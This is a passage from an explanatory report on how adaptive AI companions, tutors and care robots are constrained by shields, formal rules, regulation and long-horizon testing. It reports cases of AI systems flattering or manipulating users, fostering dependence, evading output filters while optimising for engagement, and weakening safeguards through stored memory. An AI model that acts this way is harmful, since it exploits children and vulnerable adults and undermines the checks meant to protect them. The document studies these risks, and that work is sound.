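However, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that shields guarantee safety only within the model they assume. If a shield assumes that a story takes five minutes but a tired child needs nine, it will let the story start too late. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a wrong model can also make a shield block useful behavior, and proposes repairing the rules when the software detects that an assumption has failed. An adult should approve such repairs to a child's robot, because they change the limits.

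Risks that are acceptable one at a time can also add up. If a shield permits any reply with no more than a 1 percent chance of upsetting the girl, and she hears 50 such replies, the chance that at least one upsets her could be about 40 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰, if the risks are independent). Much of the evidence for shields comes from settings far simpler and more predictable than a conversation with a seven-year-old. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates its software in small grid worlds, where an agent has to avoid lava or an opponent.

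### Temporal logic and the JESSIE cards

Many rules concern the order of events, and engineers write these in temporal logic. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including "always" (G), "next" (X), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). Two more rules for the reading robot might be:

G (she asks to stop → X the robot says goodbye)

(memory stays off) U (an adult approves it)

The first formula means that whenever she asks to stop, the robot's next action is to say goodbye. The second keeps the robot's memory off until an adult turns it on. The details of such formulas are easy to get wrong. For example, "until" strictly requires an adult to turn the memory on eventually, so engineers use a weaker operator when that may never happen.

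A finite record can show that an "always" rule was broken, but not that an "eventually" rule was. If the robot must always avoid sad farewells, a single one breaks the rule. No record is long enough to show a violation of the rule that she will eventually finish the book, because she might finish it tomorrow. Alshiekh and colleagues build their shields only from rules whose violation would show up at a definite moment.

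Software can also turn a set of formulas into a working controller, which engineers call synthesis. It treats the problem as a game in which the child may do anything the stated assumptions allow, and searches for a strategy that keeps every rule whatever she does. Sometimes no such strategy exists. For example, if the robot must always stop at 15 minutes and must never interrupt the child, no controller can follow both rules if she keeps talking past that point. It is useful to find such conflicts before a child uses the robot.

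JESSIE is a system for programming robots that makes synthesis available to people who cannot program. *Enabling Longitudinal Personalized Behavior Adaptation for Cognitively Assistive Robots* (Kubota, 2023) describes trying it on Kuri, a small social robot that gave cognitive training to people with mild cognitive impairment. A clinician lays out cards on a table. Blue cards stand for activities, such as a number game or a mindfulness exercise, and orange cards stand for events the robot can sense, such as a touch. If the clinician puts a "congratulate" card under a card for a high score, the robot congratulates the person only after a high score. The software translates the cards into temporal logic and synthesizes the controller.

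Six clinical researchers, none of whom had programmed a robot before, made eight programs that all ran to completion. They took a little over two minutes on average and gave the system a usability score of about 91 out of 100. A researcher translated the cards by hand during the study because the automatic translation was not yet finished.

The programs were also simple, with about eight cards each, of which on average fewer than one was orange. Most were therefore close to a plain list of activities and needed little synthesis. The clinicians watched the robot run their programs, so the study does not show how patients would respond to them. Even if the robot is guaranteed to follow the cards, the clinician may still have chosen the wrong ones.

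The clinicians wanted more control over adaptation than the cards gave them. They asked for feedback that varied with the person and the activity. One suggested something close to an adaptation limit, in which people could change instructions and activities but "the underlying programming wouldn't change."

### SLEEC rules and their conflicts

Temporal logic is hard for a nurse or lawyer to read. SLEEC rules, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express, use a restricted form of English with a precise meaning. Each rule has the form "when this happens, do that," often with a deadline. Exceptions follow, beginning with "unless."

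Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give rules for ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. In plain English, three of them are:

- When a meal is due, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is busy, in which case remind them later.
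- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user does not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

The rules each look reasonable, but they can conflict. Suppose a man falls and says he does not want anyone called, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by minute 3, but the fall rule forbids one before minute 4. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by cutting the ban to one minute, so that the robot can always meet the smoke deadline.

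The fall rule has a worse fault. It makes the robot leave an unconscious man on the floor without calling for help, because he cannot agree. The researchers narrow the exception to people who are responsive and do not agree. The robot must then also be able to check whether someone is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

Software can find both faults. One tool, SLEEC-TK, converts the rules into a model with a ticking clock and searches for a sequence of events in which two rules cannot both hold. Another examines the whole set at once, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) lists the five kinds of fault it detects:

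| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| A rule that nobody can ever follow | Two rules always give opposite orders for the same event |
| Rules that clash in some situations | The fall and the smoke alarm |
| A redundant rule | A 5-minute deadline beside a 2-minute one for the same call |
| Rules that forbid something necessary | No help for an unconscious man |
| Rules that allow something harmful | Nothing prevents a sad farewell |

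The software can find the last two faults only if people tell it what the system must be able to do and what it must never do, so it will miss any harm that nobody lists.

The reading robot's rules could easily conflict too. Suppose the teacher adds a rule that the robot must offer an easier story whenever the girl is upset. If the last session ended at level 3 and she gets upset at level 2, the new rule requires level 1, but the one-step rule forbids it. The robot could stop and fetch an adult, which is probably better than offering either story.

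Conflicts can also appear when someone changes a permission. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when the patient's consent changes to forbid it. Another rule requires the tracking to continue, so the controller gets stuck. Something similar could happen if a mother turned off the reading robot's memory in the middle of a story about her daughter's hamster. A rule about consent therefore also needs to specify how the system should stop an activity that is no longer permitted.

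SLEEC rules have a more basic limitation. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that they govern how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall objectives. A robot could obey every rule and still be rewarded for minutes of use, which would give it an incentive to find behavior the rules don't cover.

### Approving future changes in advance

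A regulator faces much the same problem as the girl's parents. If a company needs permission for every update to a learning product, improvements come slowly, but if it needs none, the product can become something the regulator never approved. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains that the agency authorizes certain later changes in the first application to sell a device, which suits devices designed to evolve. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

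Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. Suppose a company sells a memory-training program as a treatment for mild cognitive impairment and wants to retrain the part that chooses the difficulty. Its plan might keep the same five levels, require tests on patients whose data was not used in training, and consider whether wrong choices could frustrate people. The plan would not cover a later change that let the program chat with lonely patients in the evenings. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still need a new application.

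The plan resembles the six rules for the reading robot, since both allow a range of changes and leave everything else fixed. But a plan for retraining a product does not automatically limit how far the product can drift with one patient. The manufacturer would have to include that limit, perhaps setting it separately for each patient.

The scheme also covers only medical devices, and whether a product counts as one depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A reading robot, AI toy, companion app or general chatbot usually falls outside the scheme if it is sold for learning, fun or companionship. A robot advertised as a treatment for autism or dementia could be covered. As a result, an AI companion that a teenager uses every evening may not need a plan, even though a memory game that adjusts its difficulty does.

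The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to keep software that does not meet the legal definition of a device out of its framework. For products that do meet it, the Chamber supports assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. An AI companion that talks to a child alone would score high for independence, but this assessment would apply only if the companion met the definition of a device.

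The rules for medical devices that use generative AI are not yet settled. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess these devices for risk and monitor them after sale. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### "Excessive reassurance" has no sensor

The reading robot's rules are harder to apply when they depend on things a machine can't easily measure. A clock measures session length almost perfectly. Distress is much harder to detect, as the DREAM software's mistakes with children's expressions showed. A rule against "excessive reassurance" is even harder to apply, because people do not agree on what a detector should look for.

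Allowing only three listed reassuring phrases per session would not reliably prevent excessive reassurance. Whether reassurance is excessive depends on whether it is true, how often the child has asked for it, and what the child does afterward. Saying "you'll be fine" once is kind before a spelling test, but dangerous if the child's stomach has hurt for a week. A learning system could also get around the limit by finding comforting phrases that are not on the list.

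Zhou and colleagues call such terms open-textured, meaning they have no boundary that holds everywhere. When people disagree about them, the cause may be differences in expertise or culture rather than carelessness. Suppose teachers judge 30 of 100 replies too reassuring and parents judge 10 of them too reassuring. Training a model on the average of 20 would hide the difference between the two groups' standards, and someone would still have to decide whose standard applies.

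More elaborate logic doesn't remove this decision. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that should open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed. If the user is "highly distressed," it should open them even then. Fuzzy logic allows a condition to be partly true, so a person could be highly distressed to a degree of 0.7. That is more realistic than yes or no, but someone still has to decide how to score distress and whether 0.7 is enough to open the curtains.

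Developers of language models mostly handle vague terms with written instructions, classifiers and human review.

| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Can cover situations that nobody foresaw | The model may misread or ignore them |
| Classifier | Checks every reply in the same way | Copies its reviewers' standards and can miss disguised cases |
| Human review | Can consider the child's history | Slow, expensive and intrusive |

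Written instructions are the easiest limits to set, and parents can read them. They work better when they describe what to do. "Reassure her once, promise nothing you can't know, then help her decide whom to tell" leaves much less to the model than "Avoid excessive reassurance." But instructions don't guarantee how a chatbot will behave. Experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues showed that a few words can change its behavior in ways that their writer might not predict.

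A classifier is a second model that scores each reply, and a shield can block a reply based on its score. This makes a vague rule enforceable but not precise. If the developers set the threshold low, the robot will refuse to comfort a child who needs it, and if they set it high, flattery will get through. A system that learns from its reward may also find replies that the classifier misses, as the booking chatbot did. The classifier needs at least a count or summary of earlier replies to tell the first reassurance from the fortieth.

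A person can weigh all of this, but not for every reply. If 1,000 children each have three sessions a week with 20 replies per session, there are 60,000 replies to check each week. At ten seconds each, that takes about 167 hours. Reviewers could read a random 2 percent in a little over three hours, but to notice drift they would need to read a whole month of one child's sessions. That exposes far more of the child's private life, so the parents should agree to it first.

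The methods work best together. Written instructions can guide ordinary replies, a classifier can pick out doubtful conversations, and a person can judge those and correct the instructions. Zhou and colleagues also treat asking for human review as an action the system itself can choose. For example, a robot that is unsure whether a girl's fear is serious could tell her that this is a question for her mother, and also inform her mother.

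Designers can also avoid some vague terms by limiting what a system can say. If the reading robot chooses from 40 sentences of encouragement that the student's teacher has approved, nobody needs a classifier to judge their wording, and a simple counter can limit how often the robot uses each one. The robot will be less interesting to talk to than one that can say anything, but that may not matter much for 15 minutes of reading practice.

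## Legal limits on memory, flattery and simulated relationships

Most chatbots and AI toys fall outside the FDA's rules for medical devices, but child safety laws are starting to cover them. New York and California each passed one in 2026, and the European Commission proposed another. All three restrict what a chatbot can use from a child's earlier conversations, so they limit adaptation as well as individual messages.

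| | New York S9051B | California SB 1119 | EU KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed October 28, 2026 | Signed September 10, 2026 | Proposed September 17, 2026 |
| Start date | January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027, for most duties | None yet |
| Systems covered | Generative AI that converses and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | AI companions and general conversational chatbots |
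| People protected | Under 18 | Under 18 | Minors |

Some details may change. New York can use chapter amendments to revise a law after the governor signs it, and MultiState mentions this option for the state's new AI bills in *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). The KIDS Act still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states, and the Future of Life Institute asks for five changes in its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), published on December 7.

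### What a chatbot may remember

New York has the strictest rule. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars a chatbot from using information about a child's health, well-being or personal matters if it was obtained from the child more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session. Parents cannot waive the rule. It restricts only use, so a company does not have to delete the conversation.

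California's SB 1119 requires companies to turn off "persistent conversational memory" for children by default, and only a parent can turn it on. The law exempts information that a chatbot needs to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply preferences, including educational settings.

A June version of California's bill would have required companies to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers dropped that requirement. The enacted law lets companies keep the conversations but allows them to use a child's personal information only for purposes such as safety or providing a service the child requested. This seems to rule out using children's chats to retrain a model that serves everyone, though a company might argue that retraining is part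 of maintaining the service.

The rules are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can reopen an old conversation if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The law also seems to let companies with effective safeguards turn memory on by default for this age group, although the same provision requires them to turn it off.

The European proposal is similar to California's law. By default, chatbots could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The Commission reasons that memory lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

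The three rules apply less clearly to a system that learns without keeping notes. Suppose a companion app stores nothing a boy tells it, but raises its estimate of how long he stays when the app sounds hurt. The European rule would probably cover this estimate because the rule includes analysis derived from earlier conversations. New York's would cover it only if the estimate counts as a matter personal to the boy. California's June version also mentioned "information or analysis," but the enacted law refers to incorporating prior conversations, and a company could argue that a numerical estimate is not a conversation.

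Strict defaults protect children whose parents never open the settings, and there may be many such children. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey in which 40 percent of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but parents' answers put the figure at 26 percent. Of the children that age who used it, 14 percent said they confided in it.

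### A peanut allergy and suicidal thoughts

Suppose a ten-year-old girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she is allergic to peanuts, and on Tuesday asks it for a cookie recipe. In California the chatbot could use what she said, because it needs the information to keep her safe. The European proposal would probably allow this for the same reason. In New York the chatbot could not use the information, because an allergy is health information from an earlier session.

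A company in New York could work around this fairly easily. The chatbot could ask about allergies before giving any child a recipe. The child's mother could also enter the allergy in the account settings, since the ban covers only information that comes from the user.

The second case is more serious. Suppose a 15-year-old boy tells a chatbot on Monday night that he has been thinking about suicide, and on Tuesday he asks it a question about medicine that sounds like homework. Monday's conversation might reveal the danger, but in New York the chatbot could not use it. The law also bans unprompted questions about a child's emotions, so the chatbot could not begin by asking how he was feeling.

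An earlier New York State law, still in force, requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts (WSHU, 2025) and refer users who express them to hotlines (WSKG, 2025). The chatbot would therefore have to respond to the boy on Monday, and again on Tuesday if he raised the subject. The new law restricts what the chatbot does during a conversation, so the company could probably still have a trained person follow up.

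In California, the chatbot could use Monday's conversation to protect him. If the company decides there is a credible and imminent threat, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to his or help him connect directly to a crisis line. It should not notify the parent if that could put him in serious danger, and it must tell him when it does notify the parent.

| Rule | Can the chatbot use the allergy? | Can it use the suicidal thoughts? |
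|---|---|---|
| New York | No, unless she mentions it again | No, unless he mentions them again |
| California | Yes, for safety | Yes, for safety |
| EU proposal | Probably, for safety | Yes, for safety |

New York's decision not to include a safety exception looks like a mistake. An exception should be narrow, because opponents could fairly object that companies would stretch a broad one to cover everything, since loneliness, a quarrel at home and a skipped lunch can all be signs of danger. For example, a company could keep a short list of safety facts separate from the chatbot's other memories and use it only to avoid or respond to danger. The chatbot could then leave peanuts out of a recipe, but it couldn't tell the boy that it had been worrying about him all day.

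### Flattery, claimed relationships and time limits

Both states also restrict what a chatbot says to a child, including many behaviors that a system might learn because they keep people talking.

| Behavior | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Bans flattery and sycophancy | Restricts praise that is excessive for the context |
| Questions about feelings | Bans unprompted ones | No specific rule, but restricts encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support |
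| Claimed relationships | Bans implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | Restricts simulated romantic interest and claims to understand the child through a special relationship |
| Claimed feelings | Bans suggesting that it is human, is alive or has human emotions | Restricts claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Secrecy | Bans encouraging it | Restricts encouraging a child to hide their use |
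| Time | No limit | One hour per session and two hours per day, unless a parent changes the limits |
| Engagement | Bans outputs that put engagement above the system's safety guardrails | Restricts discouraging breaks, and turns off push notifications by default |

California's flattery rule may not apply to a chatbot that tells an angry teenager his parents are being unfair. The reply may be sycophantic, but it doesn't praise him. The June version would have covered agreement aimed at increasing engagement, but only if it was likely to undermine the child's judgment. New York's ban on sycophancy should cover such a reply. In both states, a separate rule would apply to a chatbot that told a child not to ask his parents for help, as one allegedly did in the Texas case.

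California's time limit is high. Even the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial with adults averaged less than a quarter of it. The limit might help a teenager who chats until three in the morning, but it would not affect a child who spends forty minutes a day with a chatbot instead of her friends. It also applies to each company separately, so a child who reaches the limit on one app can switch to another company's app.

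The engagement rules leave a bigger gap, because neither state prohibits training a chatbot to maximize the time children spend with it. New York's rule applies only when engagement overrides the system's guardrails, which the company largely designs. Roeingh notes that the European proposal does not expressly address training either. A company could keep rewarding the chatbot for minutes of use and filter out the forbidden sentences. The chatbot might then learn harmful behavior that the filter misses, as the booking chatbot did.

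The European proposal is also broader because Article 14 would require companies to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies." This could cover a harmful pattern of individually innocent messages, as when a girl gradually comes to confide in the arithmetic tutor instead of her mother. But companies would have to predict which designs cause dependence, and researchers still know little about that. Companies would have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small, keep monitoring them afterward.

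The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would stop children under 15 from opening accounts on certain social media platforms by themselves, but it sets no minimum age for chatbots. In November 2025, the European Parliament had called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with a parent's consent, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

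The United Kingdom has so far concentrated on sexual and romantic chatbots. According to Tech Policy Press, the government plans age checks for these and will restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on other chatbots. Critics cited by the law firm CMS say a ban on romantic chatbots could miss general companions that foster dependence. This worry is reasonable, because a child can come to confide only in a chatbot even if it is never romantic or sexual.

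### Banning a feature or requiring reasonable measures

New York prohibits companies from giving children chatbots with any of twelve "unsafe" features. California requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen behaviors. Because no filter catches everything, a company could meet California's standard and still violate New York's.

Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day to children in New York, and one in every 10,000 is a flattering reply that its filter missed, or 100 a day. New York allows a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, so if a court counted each flattering reply as a violation and imposed the maximum, the company would owe $2.5 million a day. The law does not settle whether a court should count this way, treat the flattery as one defective feature, or decide that such rare replies are not a feature at all.

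In California, the same company could defend itself by showing that it had a good filter and had tested it. If a court found the company's measures inadequate, the penalty would be up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, or up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, as can parents on their behalf, but for emotional harm they must show serious distress. New York's law leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

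A ban gives companies a stronger reason to keep improving a filter that already works fairly well. It also means the attorney general doesn't have to argue about whether a company tried hard enough. But it can push a company to make its chatbot cold, or to exclude children altogether, because slightly too warm praise could cost it money. California's approach allows for honest mistakes, but what counts as "reasonable" will be unclear until courts or regulators compare what actual companies do.

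A sensible law could ban behavior that is easy to identify and has little value, such as telling a child to keep conversations secret. For flattery, it could require reasonable measures instead, because people disagree about where encouragement ends and flattery begins.

California adopted its approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, in 2025. That bill would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviors. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* quotes Newsom's wish to protect children without effectively banning the technology. SB 1119 became milder as it moved through the legislature, where lawmakers removed punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that chatbots pose no unreasonable risk to minors (CalMatters, 2026).

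### California's assessments and audits

Before a company releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, SB 1119 also requires it to assess the risks to children, explain how it tested for them, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A substantial modification is an update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it. The requirement seems designed for product releases, so a chatbot that changes gradually with one child over six months would probably not need a new assessment.

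Companies must also hire independent auditors. Existing chatbots need a first audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years after that. If an assessment shows that an update increases the risk to children, the company needs an audit before releasing the update.

The auditor checks whether the company has set up and followed the required policies, and reviews how it tested its safeguards. The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The company sends a summary to the state attorney general and posts a shorter one online. The full report stays confidential, and the attorney general can request it only for cause.

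The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one takes effect depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, becomes law. Both set the same schedule, but one also lists rules for keeping auditors independent, including a ban on tying their pay to the results.

The audits start so late that a child who is eight when the law takes effect could be almost ten before anyone audits her chatbot. The law also exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032, so a companion app could be popular with children and still not need an audit for years. Exempt companies still have to follow the rules on memory, flattery and time, but no independent auditor has to check that they do.

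### The EU's ban on exploiting age and disability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a child's or adult's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The prohibition took effect on February 2, 2025, as the children's rights group 5Rights explains in *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*.

A system breaks the rule only if it exploits a vulnerability in a way that materially distorts the person's behavior, or is meant to, and that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Because an unintended effect counts, a company could break the rule even if its chatbot learned to exploit people without anyone planning it.

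Suppose a companion robot learns that a woman with dementia buys things when it mentions her late husband. Dementia should count as a disability, and the robot is exploiting it. If she would not otherwise have bought them, the robot has also distorted her behavior. The legal result then depends on how significant the harm is. Losing her savings would surely be significant, but an unwanted $10 subscription probably would not be.

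Loneliness is a harder case. If the robot keeps her at home by sounding sad whenever she gets ready to see her friends, she might lose most of them within a year. The act's preamble recognizes psychological harm and harm that builds up over time, so the ban could apply in principle. But someone would have to prove that the robot caused the loss, which is difficult because people with dementia often lose touch with friends anyway.

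BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) argues that the article is of limited use against AI companions because it does not clearly define the practices it prohibits, and its requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. Supporters of a high threshold can reply that an outright ban should be reserved for serious cases, because otherwise it could prohibit ordinary persuasion, such as a robot coaxing someone to eat lunch.

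Other EU rules may fill part of the gap. In May 2026, before the KIDS Act proposal, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote for the European Parliament's research service that the EU had no law specifically about AI companions, but that its data protection and digital services laws might apply. According to another article in Tech Policy Press, many chatbots fall into the AI Act's limited-risk category, which mainly requires them to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Someone with dementia may forget this disclosure soon after receiving it.

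### Little protection for vulnerable adults

The memory, flattery and time limits in New York and California protect people only until they turn 18. Autistic teenagers and young people with intellectual disabilities can lose these protections overnight, even though only their age has changed. This is right for many autistic adults, who don't need special limits, but people with moderate dementia have no equivalent protection.

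Some adults will get protections meant for children. In New York, a company must treat a user as a possible minor until it has checked their age, and it cannot accept the user's word that they are an adult. An 80-year-old who cannot work out how to prove her age might therefore get more protection than one who can. In California, a company can skip age checks if it gives everyone the children's protections.

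The rules that cover adults mostly concern suicide and disclosure. California requires a chatbot to disclose that it is artificial if a "reasonable person" would otherwise believe it was human. That standard does not help someone with dementia who believes a robot is human when most people would not. New York's law uses a more protective standard for children, based on whether a chatbot could deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. Lawmakers could write a similar standard for adults with cognitive impairment.

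General consumer law could also limit such behavior. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. But such lawsuits usually come after the harm, and someone has to notice it first.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Companies would have to help older users name an emergency contact and could not simulate their relatives. This would prohibit the disputed practice of having a robot use a daughter's voice to calm her mother, even if the voice comforted her. The draft also called for a parent's or guardian's consent before children used AI for emotional companionship, and a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

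### Objections and replies

**Tutoring tools.** The Business Council of New York State argued that New York's bill would "effectively ban minors from accessing increasingly essential online and technological tools," according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The law covers far more than companion apps. It exempts customer service and some narrow tools for research or technical help, but has no clear exemption for tutors.

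An AI tutor that calls itself a girl's teacher may be claiming to be an authority figure. If it says it likes her second paragraph best, it may be giving a personal opinion. The law's ban on pretending to be a fictional human might also stop a chatbot from playing the receptionist for an autistic teenager who wants to practice phoning the dentist. California's law is less likely to prevent this, since playing a receptionist isn't the same as claiming to be one.

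Limits on memory are a bigger problem for tutors. The reading robot in the earlier example could change the difficulty by at most one level per session, so it had to remember the last session's level. If a version built on generative AI could not use that level, it could not follow this rule, which protects the child. New York's law might allow it to, because a reading level may not count as a "personal" matter, but the law doesn't define the term. California's law is clearer on this point because it exempts educational settings.

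Supporters of New York's law can argue that a good AI tutor needs very little of what it bans. For example, a tutor can explain why the second paragraph of a student's essay is stronger than the first without claiming to like it. This argument is convincing for flattery and claimed feelings, but less so for role-play and lesson records, which New York could exempt without weakening the rest of the law.

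Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." California's reference to "excessive" praise and the EU's to "emotional dependencies" are similarly vague. The problem is worst for a company that has to train a classifier, because it needs thousands of examples of both permitted and prohibited behavior.

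New York's attorney general can issue regulations to clarify the law, but companies had only about two months between its signing and the day it took effect. Supporters can fairly answer that precise lists are easy to evade. If a law banned the sentence "I'll miss you," a chatbot could learn to say "The evening will be very quiet" instead. Published examples of permitted and forbidden conversations would help companies more than longer definitions.

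American courts protect both children's and adults' access to speech. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. A company could argue that a ban on chatbots expressing opinions also restricts speech because of its content. But in 2025 the court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, so states have some room to protect children. In the Florida case against Character.AI, a judge declined at an early stage to rule that a chatbot's output was speech.

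Supporters can argue that these laws regulate how a product is designed, not which ideas it can express. Limits on memory, notifications and time should be easier to defend this way than bans on opinions or flattery, because they apply whatever the chatbot says. Both state laws allow the rest to stand if a court strikes down one part, so the limits that bear most directly on adaptation might survive even if courts struck down the speech rules.

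Age checks raise privacy concerns because they require information about adults as well as children. New York tries to protect privacy by requiring companies to delete the information immediately and to offer at least one method that either does not need government identification or lets the user stay anonymous. California relies mainly on an age signal from the user's device or app store, which is similar to what Ambrose recommends.

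Protecting children can also mean storing their most private conversations. In California, a company that warns a parent about a threat of suicide must preserve any record showing the risk for at least three years. The record could help a family learn what a chatbot told their child, which J.F.'s mother could only partly do. But a teenager who knows the record will be kept may decide not to tell the chatbot anything.

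Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that companies will struggle with conflicting requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called an earlier version of SB 1119 too prescriptive, and a startup group said it would burden small companies disproportionately.

The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for New York's bill, counted its independence from industry as an advantage and said more than 300 of the state's mental health practitioners supported the bill. Their support shows that professionals are worried, but not that these rules will work. Once the New York and California laws are both in force, researchers could help answer that question by comparing how children fare under New York's stricter memory rule and under California's, though they would have to account for other differences between the states. A single federal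 law would be simpler for companies, but if it had New York's gap for suicidal thoughts, that gap would exist nationwide.

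## Checking that a system stays within its limits

When a company tests a chatbot before release, the system has no stored information about its future users. Six months later, a lonely teenager may be talking to the same model, now with two hundred stored memories about him. A robot that learns may have updated its policy thousands of times by then. Results from pre-release tests may no longer hold for either system.

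In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how memory affects five language models' responses to requests they should refuse, on subjects such as self-harm and financial crime. Each model answered with and without three harmless memories from a user's earlier conversations. GPT-4o complied with 14.5 percent of the requests without memory and 24.5 to 29.3 percent with it, depending on the memory system. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 9 percent to as much as 30.9 percent. All 25 combinations of model and memory system did worse on average than the same model without memory.

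The memories seem to have made harmful requests look innocent. For example, one model with a stored memory that its user liked hiking treated a harmful request as a question about campfires. The effect was strongest when the memories matched the subject of the request, so months of conversations about depression could weaken a chatbot's safeguards where a depressed user most needs them. These models are well behind today's best, so the percentages are probably out of date. Any company could repeat the comparison on its current model, but testing only the version without memory would not show whether memory weakens its safeguards.

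### What a proof can cover

The most reliable check is to go through everything a system could do, which is possible only when the list is short. The reading robot in the earlier example had five story levels and a 15-minute limit. Its situation at any moment consists of the level at the end of the last session (5 possibilities), the current level (5), the minutes elapsed (16, counting zero), whether the girl is upset (2) and whether memory is on (2). Multiplying these gives 1,600 situations, and a computer can check them all against the robot's formal rules in less than a second.

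The proof should cover the shield, the program that blocks forbidden actions, rather than the policy, because the policy keeps learning and a proof about it could be out of date after the next session. Every action the policy proposes has to pass through the shield, so a proof about the shield still holds when the policy changes.

A chatbot that can say anything has far too many possible outputs for this method. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences of 50 words. Engineers can still prove that the software around the model behaves as intended, for example that memory stays off until a parent turns it on, but they cannot prove in this way that the chatbot will never flatter a child. Even for the reading robot, the proof holds only if the distress detector is right.

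### A month with a simulated user

Where nobody can prove that a system stays within a limit, testers have to try a sample of conversations. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 432 trials, each covering 30 simulated days with up to seven exchanges a day. Six models played companions for four age groups, from a helper for three-to-six-year-olds to a very humanlike companion for people in their twenties.

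A language model wrote the user's side of the conversation. After each day, the software saved a summary for the companion to use later. It also adjusted the simulated user's psychological state, including traits such as separation anxiety, by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another model scored the companion's safety that day from 0 to 4. Its scores agreed well with those of three experts on a sample of 100 episodes.

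By day 30, the average score was at least as high as the first day's score in only 37.5 to 55.6 percent of trials, depending on the model. Most of the decline came in the first 20 days, so Shen and colleagues recommend simulating at least that long.

Shen and colleagues' result is weaker evidence of worsening behavior than it appears. Suppose a companion scored 3 or 4 at random each day, with equal chances, and never got worse. Only trials that started with a 4 could drop below their starting score, and they would do so at the first 3. About 50 percent of trials would therefore show a drop, which is in the middle of the range the paper reports. A better test would compare the first five days with the last five, and run a second copy whose memory is wiped every night. The second copy would help show whether a decline came from the companion's memory, since the simulated users were changing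 too and might have caused it.

Another of their findings, which doesn't depend on this measure, is that all six models scored lower with moderately vulnerable users than with highly or less vulnerable ones when simulated teenagers tested the limits of intimacy. This may be because hints of distress don't trigger the safeguards that open distress does. A tester who simulates only children in crisis would miss these lower scores.

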